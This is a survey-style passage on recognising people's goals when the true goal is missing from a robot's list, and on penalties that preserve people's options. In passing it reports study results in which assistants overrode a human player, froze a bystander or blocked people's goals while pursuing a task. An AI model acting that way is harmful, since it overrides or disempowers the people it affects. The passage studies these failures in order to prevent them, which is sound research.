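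*General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky, 2026) presents a related method, GC-AURA. It trains one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that takes the goal as an input, so the same policy covers a range of goals. For new goals, GC-AURA can use this policy unchanged, train it a little more if a goal is unusual, or retrieve a stored policy. The unchanged policy was good enough for a simulated robot arm.

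In an earlier workshop paper, *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) trained a general policy for a four-room maze in about 2 million updates. A policy for just one goal took about 300,000 updates in one run and failed to converge within 2 million in another. Even if every single-goal run went as well as the better one, training the general policy would take fewer updates than training separate policies for seven or more goals. These figures measure training speed, not how accurately the system recognizes goals.

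GC-AURA also returns the most probable goal in the supplied set, so it can't detect an unlisted goal on its own. Its policy could in principle score a person's path against unlisted places, but someone, or some program, would still have to choose which places to try.

### Building goals from known parts

In the research proposal mentioned earlier, Kaminka distinguishes two open challenges. The first is recognizing combinations of known goals, as when someone interleaves actions that serve two of them. The second is recognizing novel goals, which the person knows but the observer doesn't. Yankovich and Kaminka (2026) address combinations in *A Model-Based approach for Recognizing Unknown Goal Combinations*, an extended abstract for a workshop, so this work is at an early stage.

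Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations. Twenty goals form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size, not counting the different orders in which the agent might pursue them. A recognizer that runs a planner for every candidate can't try every combination.

A combination of goals can explain some behavior that no single goal explains. In the earlier example from Masters and Sardina, a cook who peels potatoes and then cracks eggs may be making both boiled potatoes and fried eggs. But no combination of the listed dishes explains why the cook heats the oven.

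A related problem arises when the observer knows a person's main goal but not everything they expect to happen on the way. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) studies users whose model of a task differs from the robot's. For example, a user may believe that every route to the loading bay passes the charging station, and so never ask the robot to recharge. The method treats bottleneck states, which are hard to avoid on the way to the goal, as possible unstated subgoals. It then uses the fewest questions needed to find a policy that is sure to achieve what the user wants. This can uncover an unstated subgoal, but only if the subgoal is a bottleneck and the user answers.

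### Proposing goals from what a person has done

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) works without a supplied list of candidate goals. Its task resembles the earlier block-stacking example, in which the candidate words were *year*, *yeast* and *tray*, but the goal can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell.

An observer could treat every such word as a candidate, but it would have to simulate how a person would plan for each one. The algorithm of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead keeps at most $N$ words in memory. After each action it does the following:

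1. Propose new goals. The program looks at the partial word that the person has just stacked and draws $N$ completions from a model of which letters tend to follow one another. If the stack doesn't look like part of a word, the program considers whether the person was trying to reach a block underneath.
2. Simulate the person. For each new word, a planner with a limited computing budget works out how someone spelling that word would have acted from the start.
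3. Weight the new goals by how well they explain all the actions so far.
4. Update the old goals by multiplying their weights by the probability of the latest action.
5. Resample. The program draws $N$ words from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merges duplicates.

In simplified notation, the weight of a new goal $g$ at step $t$ is

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,P(a_1,\dots,a_t \mid g)}{q(g \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

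Here $P(g)$ is the prior, based on how common the word is. The likelihood comes from the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$, and $q$ is the probability that the program would propose this word in the current situation. Dividing by $q$ keeps a word from gaining weight just because the program proposes it often. If the program proposes one word four times as often as another, the division cuts the weight of each copy of that word to a quarter, relative to copies of the other.

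Suppose the person puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, and the program proposes *pink*. The person then puts *t* on top of *p*. Someone spelling *pink* would have no reason to cover the *p*, so the weight of *pink* drops and resampling will probably remove it. Under the letter model alone, *pink* would still be a good completion of *ink*.

A new goal gets credit for explaining actions that came before it. Sterkenburg and de Heide showed that this is dangerous if someone can keep inventing hypotheses to fit the past. The risk is smaller here because each word's prior is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what the person has done.

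The program can still assign high probability to a wrong goal. Between proposals, it has a fixed list of at most $N$ words, and one of them ranks highest even if all of them fit badly. But unlike the robot with two walls, it gets new candidates after the next action. A designer could also run a predictive check on the highest-ranked word, since the planner already computes the probability of each action.

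### Comparing the algorithm with people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm against the guesses of 100 people in 16 word-stacking scenarios. Each person saw eight scenarios, which paused at intervals so they could add or delete guesses. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses, so each extra guess lowered the payment. The researchers excluded about a fifth of the responses, mostly from people who added guesses but never deleted any.

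They compared the algorithm with the letter model alone and with exact inference over every possible word (145 to 807 words, depending on the scenario). The overlap in the table is one if two sets of probabilities are identical and zero if they have no words in common.

| Source of guesses | Overlap with human guesses |
|---|---|
| Open-ended algorithm | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 |
| Letter model alone | 0.30 to 0.32 |
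| Other people | 0.44 |

The algorithm matched people's guesses best when it kept only two words. Its lead is small, and the researchers tuned the models to fit those same guesses. Individual scenarios give clearer evidence that people combine proposing goals with inverse planning. In one, the person puts *m* on top of *f*, which makes no sense for someone spelling *make* or *fake*. The participants, the algorithm and exact inference all shifted toward *take*, but the letter model did not.

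The quality of the proposals also matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried a crude proposer that completes any stack of blocks, whether or not the person has just touched it. The table shows the average probability that the algorithm gave to the true word with this proposer and with the one described above.

| Words kept | Crude proposer | Better proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.153 |
| 50 | 0.160 | 0.176 |

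Inverse planning can therefore make up for much of a proposer's weakness, but only if it has enough proposals to choose from.

Some scenarios were garden paths, in which the first few moves suggested a plausible but wrong word. In one, *atom* and *custom* seemed likely early on, and both the participants and the two-word algorithm still favored them at the eighth step. People held on to such guesses longer than versions of the algorithm that kept more words, because those versions proposed many new words after every action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may instead choose when to look for new explanations. A robot could do the same by running its proposer only after a misfit alarm, which would save computing time but make the robot depend on the alarm.

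This test has a large space of possible goals, but every true goal was an English word. The participants knew this, and the algorithm considered only English words, so it would have no correct hypothesis for someone who was spelling a surname or sorting the blocks by color.

### Combining actions, language and questions

Ghose and colleagues built BALI, a system for a robot that helps a person cook without a list of possible meals. The person starts with a vague request such as "something sweet and healthy" and begins to cook. After each action, a language model proposes meals that fit both the request and the actions so far, scores them, and drops any that no longer fit. BALI then plans a few steps ahead and picks an action that helps with the likely meals. It asks a question if it is uncertain enough about the meal to justify interrupting the person.

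Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, in which the true meal was one of 30 recipes the robot had not seen. A mistake is a step the recipe didn't need.

| Method | Best guess correct | Mistakes per session |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 13.1 |
| Dialogue only | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 4.1 |
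| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9% | 3.1 |

Without questions, BALI was barely better than the other methods at naming the meal, though it made far fewer mistakes. The true meal was among its top three guesses 98 percent of the time, so its problem was mostly ranking the proposals, not coming up with the right one. Asking an average of about two questions per session fixed much of the ranking problem.

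One of the reported results doesn't fit the others. Ghose and colleagues say that with questions, the last wrong guess came within the first 7 percent of the session. If so, the best guess should have been right at least 93 percent of the time, but the reported figure is 75 to 79 percent.

The 30 recipes were all for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies or parfaits, which are in any language model's training data. The results show that a robot doesn't need a list of candidate goals when the goals are familiar, but they give little evidence about rare or private goals. The simulated cooks also never made mistakes or changed their minds. The only trials with real people were three demonstrations with members of the research group, in which the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step.

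Detailed knowledge of the goals still helped. In a separate test, BALI had the full list of recipes and many ways to cook each one. With questions, its best guess was right 95 percent of the time and it made no mistakes.

BALI's rule for when to ask a question has the same weakness as active goal recognition when every proposed goal is wrong. The rule depends on how evenly probability is spread over the proposed goals, so BALI doesn't ask if it is confident in one wrong goal.

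Other systems also use language models to propose hypotheses. In an example from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), Carol has to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise party without knowing what Alice likes. A language model writes 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes, and inverse planning then weighs them. *AutoToM* (2025) samples hypotheses about what a person believes or wants, removes the unlikely ones and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

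In *AutoToM*, a language model both proposes goals and estimates the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule. This makes the method easy to apply to new situations, but a model that rarely proposes a certain goal may also underrate that goal when it does propose it. The word-stacking algorithm avoids this problem by using a separate planner to evaluate the proposed goals.

### How well language models weigh a list of goals

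Gusmão and colleagues tested how reliably language models identify an agent's goal when the list of candidates is complete. The table gives the share of problems in which the true goal was among the top-scoring candidates, averaged over four domains. The landmark method, which uses no language model, counts how many of each goal's required steps have already occurred.

| Recognizer | 10% of actions seen | All actions seen |
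|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS did better than the landmark method on sparse evidence partly because it named more goals per problem, about five compared with 1.3. When all the actions were visible, GPT-OSS named about as few goals as the landmark method and was nearly as accurate.

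GPT-4o barely improved with ten times as much evidence. A recognizer like this would be a poor choice for detecting a missing goal, because misfit usually becomes clear only as evidence accumulates. The models also tended to neglect candidates in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favored the first one. These biases are a problem for efforts to make a recognizer safer by giving it a longer list.

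In one problem, GPT-OSS wrote that it could not infer the goal and gave every candidate the same score. The scores had to add up to one, so this was the closest it could come to answering "none of these". But it did so because some of the person's actions were missing from the observations, and it mistook the gaps for impossible moves.

GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model when Gusmão and colleagues ran the tests, so newer models may do better. The prompt also made the models give their scores before their reasoning. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether the opposite order would help.

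### Why a longer list is not enough

A designer can use a language model to list hundreds of candidate goals quickly. A longer list is more likely to include the true goal, but it also makes it more likely that a wrong goal will fit the agent's behavior by accident. Shamir and Mirsky found that GRAML's accuracy in the parking task fell as the number of candidate goals rose, because paths to different goals started to look alike.

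A listed goal can also fit behavior by accident, which hides the misfit. Suppose someone wanders at random for six steps. If the robot's list has only the north wall (A) and the east wall (B), there is a 35 percent chance that one of them explains the walk better than random walking does. With all four walls on the list, the chance is 61 percent. Bayes' rule partly reduces this risk, because each goal's share of the prior shrinks as the list grows. If the robot compares random walking with the average likelihood of the listed goals, the chance that the goals fit better is 17 percent with two walls and 27 percent with four.

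A wrong candidate goal is more dangerous when it is close to the true goal than when it is chosen at random. Suppose the designer adds the northwest corner to the candidate goals but still leaves out the window. All six of the person's steps (west, west, west, north, west, west) lead toward the corner. With $\beta = 1$, the corner's likelihood is 0.0073, almost as high as the 0.0086 for a goal on the west wall. If A, B and the corner have equal priors, the corner's posterior is 0.98.

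The longer list has made the robot's prediction better, since it now expects the person to go west or north. But it has also weakened the alarms. The flag rule of Bobu and colleagues stays silent, because the most probable $\beta$ for the corner is the highest value the robot considers. The check that counts steps west becomes slower:

| Best-fitting goal on the list | Tail probability, 6 steps | Tail probability, 12 steps |
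|---|---|---|
| North wall | 0.0015 | 0.000004 |
| Northwest corner | 0.063 | 0.007 |

The robot could now put its crate in front of the window, as long as the person can still reach the corner another way.

A program that proposes goals as it goes along needs fewer candidates at any one time, but it can miss the true goal. Suppose each proposal has a 1 percent chance of being correct. A program that makes two proposals per step has an 89 percent chance of missing the goal over six steps, and one that makes fifty has a 5 percent chance. Resampling can also discard a correct proposal while misleading evidence favors another goal.

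More proposals don't help if the program can't express the goal. If the robot's map shows the window as part of the wall, the program will never propose "open the window". So even when the robot can add goals to its list, it still needs a predictive check or a catch-all hypothesis with its own model of movement.

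## Protecting a person's options when no listed goal fits

The robot may have to act before anyone has found the missing goal. It still has things to carry and put down, and any of them could end up in the person's way. An option-preservation penalty is meant to prevent this. In a simple form, it adds up the extra steps that an action $a$ causes for each goal $G$, weighted by the goal's posterior probability:

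$$\text{penalty}(a) = \sum_G P(G)\,\big(d_a(G) - d(G)\big)$$

Here $d(G)$ is the number of steps the person needs to reach $G$, and $d_a(G)$ is the number they need after the robot has acted.

### Where to park a trolley

Suppose the robot has to park a trolley just north, east or west of the person walking to the window. Anyone who goes that way needs 4 extra steps to get around it. The table shows the expected penalty for each position under three beliefs.

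| Belief | North | East | West | Robot parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ fixed at 1: north wall (A) 0.9975, east wall (B) 0.0025 | 3.99 | 0.01 | 0 | West |
| $\beta$ inferred: A 0.62, B 0.38 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | West |
| Unlisted goals 0.90, split equally between the west and south walls | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 | East |

The first two beliefs are based on the person's first six steps. The third is based on twelve steps, when the probability of the direction-keeping catch-all reaches 0.90 and A has nearly all of the remaining 0.10.

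With either of the first two beliefs, the robot parks exactly where the person is going, because none of the listed goals is to the west.

Spreading the probability more evenly over the same list doesn't help, and it can make the robot slower to protect the west side. If $c$ is the probability of unlisted goals, still split between west and south, then parking west has a penalty of $2c$. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, parking east has a penalty of only $0.01(1-c)$, and the robot switches from west to east once $c$ exceeds about 0.5 percent. If the listed goals instead share the remaining probability in the ratio 0.62 to 0.38, the penalty for parking east is $1.5(1-c)$, and the robot doesn't switch until $c$ exceeds about 43 percent. The wider belief moves probability from A to B, so the robot protects the direction the person has been walking away from.

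### Penalties that use a list of others' goals

Published penalties differ in what they count as harm. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, count the goals that a plan puts out of other agents' reach. Their list $H$ contains pairs of a goal $G$ and an agent $i$ who might want it, each with a weight $w$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \text{ can no longer reach } G\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

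If each weight is the probability that agent $i$ acts next and has goal $G$, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to block whichever agent acts next.

In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oil, and the truck can clean up to three squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck blocks all three goals if it takes the direct route, but only one if it takes another route and cleans the right squares.

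Klassen and colleagues tested the method on 12 planning problems with two to four listed goals each. An ordinary planner blocked at least one listed goal in five of the problems. The goal-preserving planner blocked only one goal, in one problem, but it took 14 to 97 seconds per problem, compared with half a second or less. They also tried plans that change as little of the world as possible. In one problem, this reduced unneeded changes from six to two but blocked a listed goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable.

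A score that counts only blocked goals would be zero for all three trolley positions, because a 4-step detour doesn't make any wall unreachable. Klassen and colleagues suggest adding costs to cover such cases. They also define a policy side effect, which occurs when another agent can no longer reach a goal by following its own plan, even if a different route exists. The trolley would have this effect on someone walking straight to the window, but the robot would count it only if the window and the route were on its list.

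Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, replace the count with value functions. A value function $V$ gives the total reward that someone can expect from a given situation onward. When the robot finishes its task in situation $s'$, it receives

$$r_{\text{total}} = \alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s')$$

The robot's own reward is $r_1$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ sets how much others matter. The designer can choose among three versions of $F$:

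| Version | $F(s')$ |
|---|---|
| Expected value | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ |
| Worst case | $\min_V V(s')$ |
| Losses only | $\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$ |

The last version, which counts only losses, compares $s'$ with the starting situation $s_0$, so the robot gains nothing by making people better off than they were. In one test, six agents with different entrances all want to play with a doll, and the first has to decide where to leave it. With the expected-value version, the first agent leaves the doll near the majority, and with the worst-case version, it makes the longest distance as short as possible. With the losses-only version, it puts the doll back where it was, because any other place would be worse for one of the agents.

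This kind of caution doesn't help when the person's goal is missing from the list. Suppose the trolley robot parks on the side that minimizes the worst-case number of extra steps across the listed goals. That number is 4 for north, 4 for east and 0 for west, so the robot still parks west. If it adds the west and south walls to the list, the number is 4 for every side, and it has no basis for choosing.

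The main version assumes that others act only after the robot has finished, as when students take turns in a shared kitchen. In an earlier preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also cover agents who act at the same time. The robot's reward at every step then includes a share of what the others are probably receiving:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \alpha_1 r_1 + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r_{ij}$$

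Here $r_{ij}$ is the $j$-th reward function that agent $i$ might have. In one test, two agents both needed the only key to a factory and lost one point per step. When the first agent didn't consider the second, it left with the key. With a caring coefficient of just over 0.011, it spent one extra step returning the key, and the second agent's total rose from −123 to −33.

In nearly all these experiments, the acting agent knew what the others valued, so the results don't show what happens when a goal is missing from its list. The published version warns that an inaccurate distribution over value functions could lead to harmful behavior. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot preserving the goals on its list could disrupt the environment further and block goals that nobody had considered. The trolley robot does this when it parks on the west side to keep the routes to the north and east walls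 clear.

### Treating every state as a possible goal

A designer can avoid guessing what people want by giving every possible state of the world the same weight. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for keeping future tasks achievable, where each task is to reach one particular state. Writing $w$ for the importance of future tasks, the extra reward in state $s$ is

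$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = w\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

$N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $s$ to state $i$, and $F(i)$ is one divided by the number of states. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a state 20 steps away contributes 0.36 to the sum before weighting. A detour that adds 4 steps lowers this to 0.29, and blocking all access to the state lowers it to zero.

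This reward alone gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. Once someone eats a plate of sushi, every future task that involves it becomes impossible, so the agent benefits from taking the plate away first. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a baseline, meaning what would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. When outcomes are certain, each state then contributes the smaller of $\gamma^{n}$ and $\gamma^{n'}$, where $n$ is the number of steps needed to reach that state from the agent's actual situation and $n'$ is the number needed from the baseline situation. The agent can't gain by saving the sushi because the person eats it in the baseline.

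The method was tested in small grid worlds. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode: taking the sushi, breaking a vase, or pushing boxes where they can't be recovered.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes with coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

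The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. An agent that used a neural network to approximate it still caused about one side effect per episode with three boxes, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

Misfit has no effect on this reward, because the weights don't depend on anyone's behavior. For the same reason, the reward also leaves out useful evidence about where the person is going. In an open room, about as many states lie to the west as to the north or east. If the trolley robot gives each of the four walls a weight of 0.25, parking on any side has an expected penalty of 1 step. Weighting places equally helps more when the room is uneven. If half of the places someone could go lie beyond a doorway to the west, parking there has an expected penalty of 2 steps.

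The method also measures what the agent can reach, which may not be what a person can reach. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their approach with a simplified future-task reward that has no baseline. In one kitchen scenario, the robot's cooking leaves traces of peanut, and the next cook has an allergy. The robot with the future-task reward cleaned up well enough for its own needs, but the next cook couldn't work at all. The robot that considered the next cook's abilities took one more step to disinfect the kitchen, and the next cook lost no time.

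Goals can still be missing in practice. The neural network version learns from 100 stored states that the agent has encountered, so it isn't trained directly on states the agent has never reached. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest learning the weights from human feedback. This could make the weights more realistic but bring back the original problem if nobody mentioned the window in their feedback.

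### Measuring how many options a person has

Other methods try to keep a person's options open without saying what any of the options are for. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train a helper to increase the choice available to another agent, the leader. They measure choice in three ways, where $S_{t+n}$ is the leader's state after $n$ steps:

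- Discrete choice is the number of states that the leader could be in after $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy $H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$, which is highest when the leader is equally likely to end up in many different states.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is the easiest to compute.

The first test of these measures used a grid where only the helper could hold a door open. A helper that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future opened the door and let the leader reach an apple. A second test left the door open and moved the apple to the far end of a dead-end corridor. Helpers that looked far ahead stayed out of the way, but a helper with a short horizon blocked the corridor because the leader has few options in a dead end.

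The person's window has the same problem. Counting the cell they are in, a person can reach 25 cells within three steps in the open but only 16 at the window. A robot that maximizes this number therefore has a reason to keep the person away from the window. A designer can avoid this by instead penalizing the robot for removing options that the person would have had if the robot had done nothing.

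Another weakness of immediate choice is that it depends on how the person behaves as well as where they can go. Someone who picks each step at random has an immediate choice of 2 bits, while someone heading for the north wall under the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$ has 1.68 bits, even though both can walk in any direction. If the robot takes the action probabilities from its list of goals, a missing goal will also distort this measure.

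Training on immediate choice worked well in two larger tests, though. In a foraging game that required cooperation, a helper trained this way did about as well for the leader as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, whereas its reward changes only when the leader is caught.

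Empowerment is a related measure of how much control someone has over their future. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as the largest amount of information that a person's next $T$ actions can carry about the state they end up in:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A_{1:T})} I(A_{1:T};\, S_T \mid s)$$

When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. In the open, the person can reach 25 states in three steps, which gives $\log_2 25 = 4.64$ bits of empowerment. At the window, they have 4 bits. Du and colleagues multiply the person's empowerment by a constant and add it to the assistant's usual reward.

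One test compared this with goal inference, including a case where the true goal was missing from the candidates. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
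| Goal inference, true goal on a list of two | 100% | 100% |
| Goal inference, true goal missing from a list of two | 92% | 55% |
| Goal inference, every cell on the list | 90% | 50% |
| Empowerment | 100% | 100% |

When goal inference failed, the assistant put a block on top of the person's true goal. The person then stopped and waited beside the block, so the assistant received no further evidence and never corrected its mistake. Listing every cell as a possible goal didn't solve the problem, because the assistant was then too uncertain and still sometimes covered the true goal.

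Empowerment was slower when goal inference worked. From the center, the person needed an average of 4.8 steps with empowerment and 2.6 with a correct list of two goals. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the methods. They point out that an assistant that switched to empowerment after getting stuck would move the block, because moving it would give the person more places to go.

They did not build or test this combination, and their assistant had no way to detect that its list was wrong. None of the experiments on options described here combines a misfit detector with an option-preservation penalty, so they don't show whether an alarm would come early enough to change where a robot leaves a trolley, or how harmful false alarms would be. Du and colleagues' grid would be a good place to start, with an assistant that infers goals until the person's behavior fits none on its list, then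 switches to protecting the person's options.

Du and colleagues also tested a simpler stand-in for empowerment in a game where 20 people tried to land a spacecraft with help from a copilot program. People landed 33 percent of the time when the copilot's reward included this measure, and 17 percent when it didn't. But when the measure had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

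### Choosing a fallback

When a misfit alarm goes off and the robot can't ask the person, it could weight unlisted goals by the person's recent movement, keep states reachable, prefer reversible actions, or delay. These rules differ more clearly in the trolley example if a table already occupies the east side, leaving only north and west. The robot uses the direction-keeping catch-all, whose probability rises from 0.36 after six steps to 0.88 after two more steps west.

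| Steps seen | Penalty for north | Penalty for west, unlisted goals split between west and south | Penalty for west, unlisted goals weighted by recent movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The last column uses the person's recent movement, which is mostly west, to put all the probability of unlisted goals on the west wall. This doubles the penalty for parking there, but that isn't enough to change the robot's decision after six steps. In general, the robot parks north once the probability of unlisted goals exceeds one half, compared with two thirds if it splits that probability evenly. This rule makes the best use of the evidence, but it fails if the person is only going west to get around something.

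Waiting for two steps changes the robot's choice from west to north with either weighting. Waiting helps a lot here because each step west is strong evidence for an unlisted goal. It helps less if the person is standing still, as in Du and colleagues' test.

With equal weights on all four walls, the reachable-states rule gives north and west the same penalty of 1 step, both before and after the wait. The rule doesn't help choose between two small detours, but it can stop the robot from blocking the only door to another room. It is also the only one of the four rules that works before the person has moved.

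A robot can help protect a person's options by choosing actions that can be reversed. If it leaves the trolley's wheels unlocked, it can move the trolley when the person comes near. However, it has to keep watching for the person, and moving the trolley doesn't recover steps the person has already lost. The person also has to be able to reverse the action. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't.

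Reversibility works poorly as the robot's only rule. In Krakovna and colleagues' test with one box, every route to the goal made it impossible to restore the starting state. The agent rewarded for reversibility lost that reward whichever route it took, so it chose the shortest one and irreversibly pushed the box into a corner.

These rules can work together because they address different degrees of harm. A robot could refuse to block the only route to any place, use recent movement to choose among small detours, and wait or keep its action reversible when the drawbacks are small. This combination is a proposal based on the separate results and the example, and it would need testing with people whose goals the designer had withheld from the list.

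### When doing nothing is harmful

Penalties that compare an action with doing nothing treat inaction as harmless. Krakovna and colleagues defend this by saying that the baseline is what happens by default, and that the agent doesn't cause bad default outcomes. So if someone else had left a trolley in front of the window, the robot would receive no penalty for leaving it there.

The choice of baseline matters even for harm that the agent causes. In one example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the agent compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, it has no reason to close the door, because once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. If it compares the outcome with doing nothing from the start, it has a reason to close the door, because the vase would have stayed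 intact had the agent never opened it.

The same thing can happen when a misfit alarm comes late. If the robot has already parked the trolley on the west side, leaving it there counts as doing nothing. The robot needs to compare the room as it is now with how it would have been without the trolley, and to recalculate the penalty whenever its beliefs about the person change.

A designer can go further and reward the robot for improving people's options. With the expected-value version, the robot in Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' kitchen took one extra step to switch on the oven for the next cook, which saved the cook two steps. But rewarding improvements once again gives the robot a reason to take someone's sushi. A robot whose list of goals is wrong may also put extra effort into improvements that nobody wants.

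### Options that conflict

No robot can keep every option open for everyone. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a robot that has to leave a key where others can get it. Five agents may need the key, and each can enter only some of the rooms. With a caring coefficient of 1, the robot left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. With a coefficient of 5, it chose a room that four could enter, and with 25, it walked to a common area open to all five.

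In another of their tests, however, the average reward of the two agents fell when the first agent cared so much that it carried extra materials for the second. The robot may also avoid finishing its task, because some versions of the penalty apply only at the end. Krakovna and colleagues set the importance of future tasks as high as possible while still letting the agent complete its current one. This rule is workable for a single task, but it doesn't determine whose options should come first.

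Some people also want things that reduce their own options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) calls this perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment, since pursuing one goal can limit a person's capacity to pursue others. Walking to a window and landing a spacecraft are mild examples. This is less of a problem for a robot that only avoids removing options than for one that tries to add them, because the first robot has no reason to stop people from giving up options themselves.

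Another difficulty is that one person's options can come at another's expense. The person walking to the window is a bystander if the robot is moving the trolley for someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure how much an assistant $\pi$ that serves one user reduces a bystander's empowerment:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's total empowerment over an episode, with later moments weighted less, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an assistant that acts at random. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero.

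Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grids with boxes and walls, 100 for each level of ability. They trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
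| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no reason to harm the bystander, whose empowerment wasn't part of their reward. In some grids, the assistant ended up standing on the bystander's goal. In others, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. A penalty that compares the assistant's behavior with doing nothing would miss the second harm. Yang and colleagues' measure includes it because the comparison is with an assistant that acts at random, which sometimes frees the bystander by accident.

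The high figure for freezing is especially relevant to a robot that relies on goal inference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to stop them. The assistant that maximized empowerment modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less incentive to freeze the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the others. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and they say there is no correct answer about whom to prioritize. Computing the sum also requires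 the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a room full of strangers.

Penalties based on goals can create a similar conflict. In one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' examples, an agent that cares a lot about a neighbor's garden builds a fence around it, and a third agent has to take a longer route. A misfit alarm can have the same effect if it makes the robot focus on one person. If the trolley robot parks on the east side to keep the window clear, someone else who is going to the east wall has to walk the 4 extra steps. The robot should therefore add up the expected penalties for everyone in the room, using a separate catch-all probability for each person.
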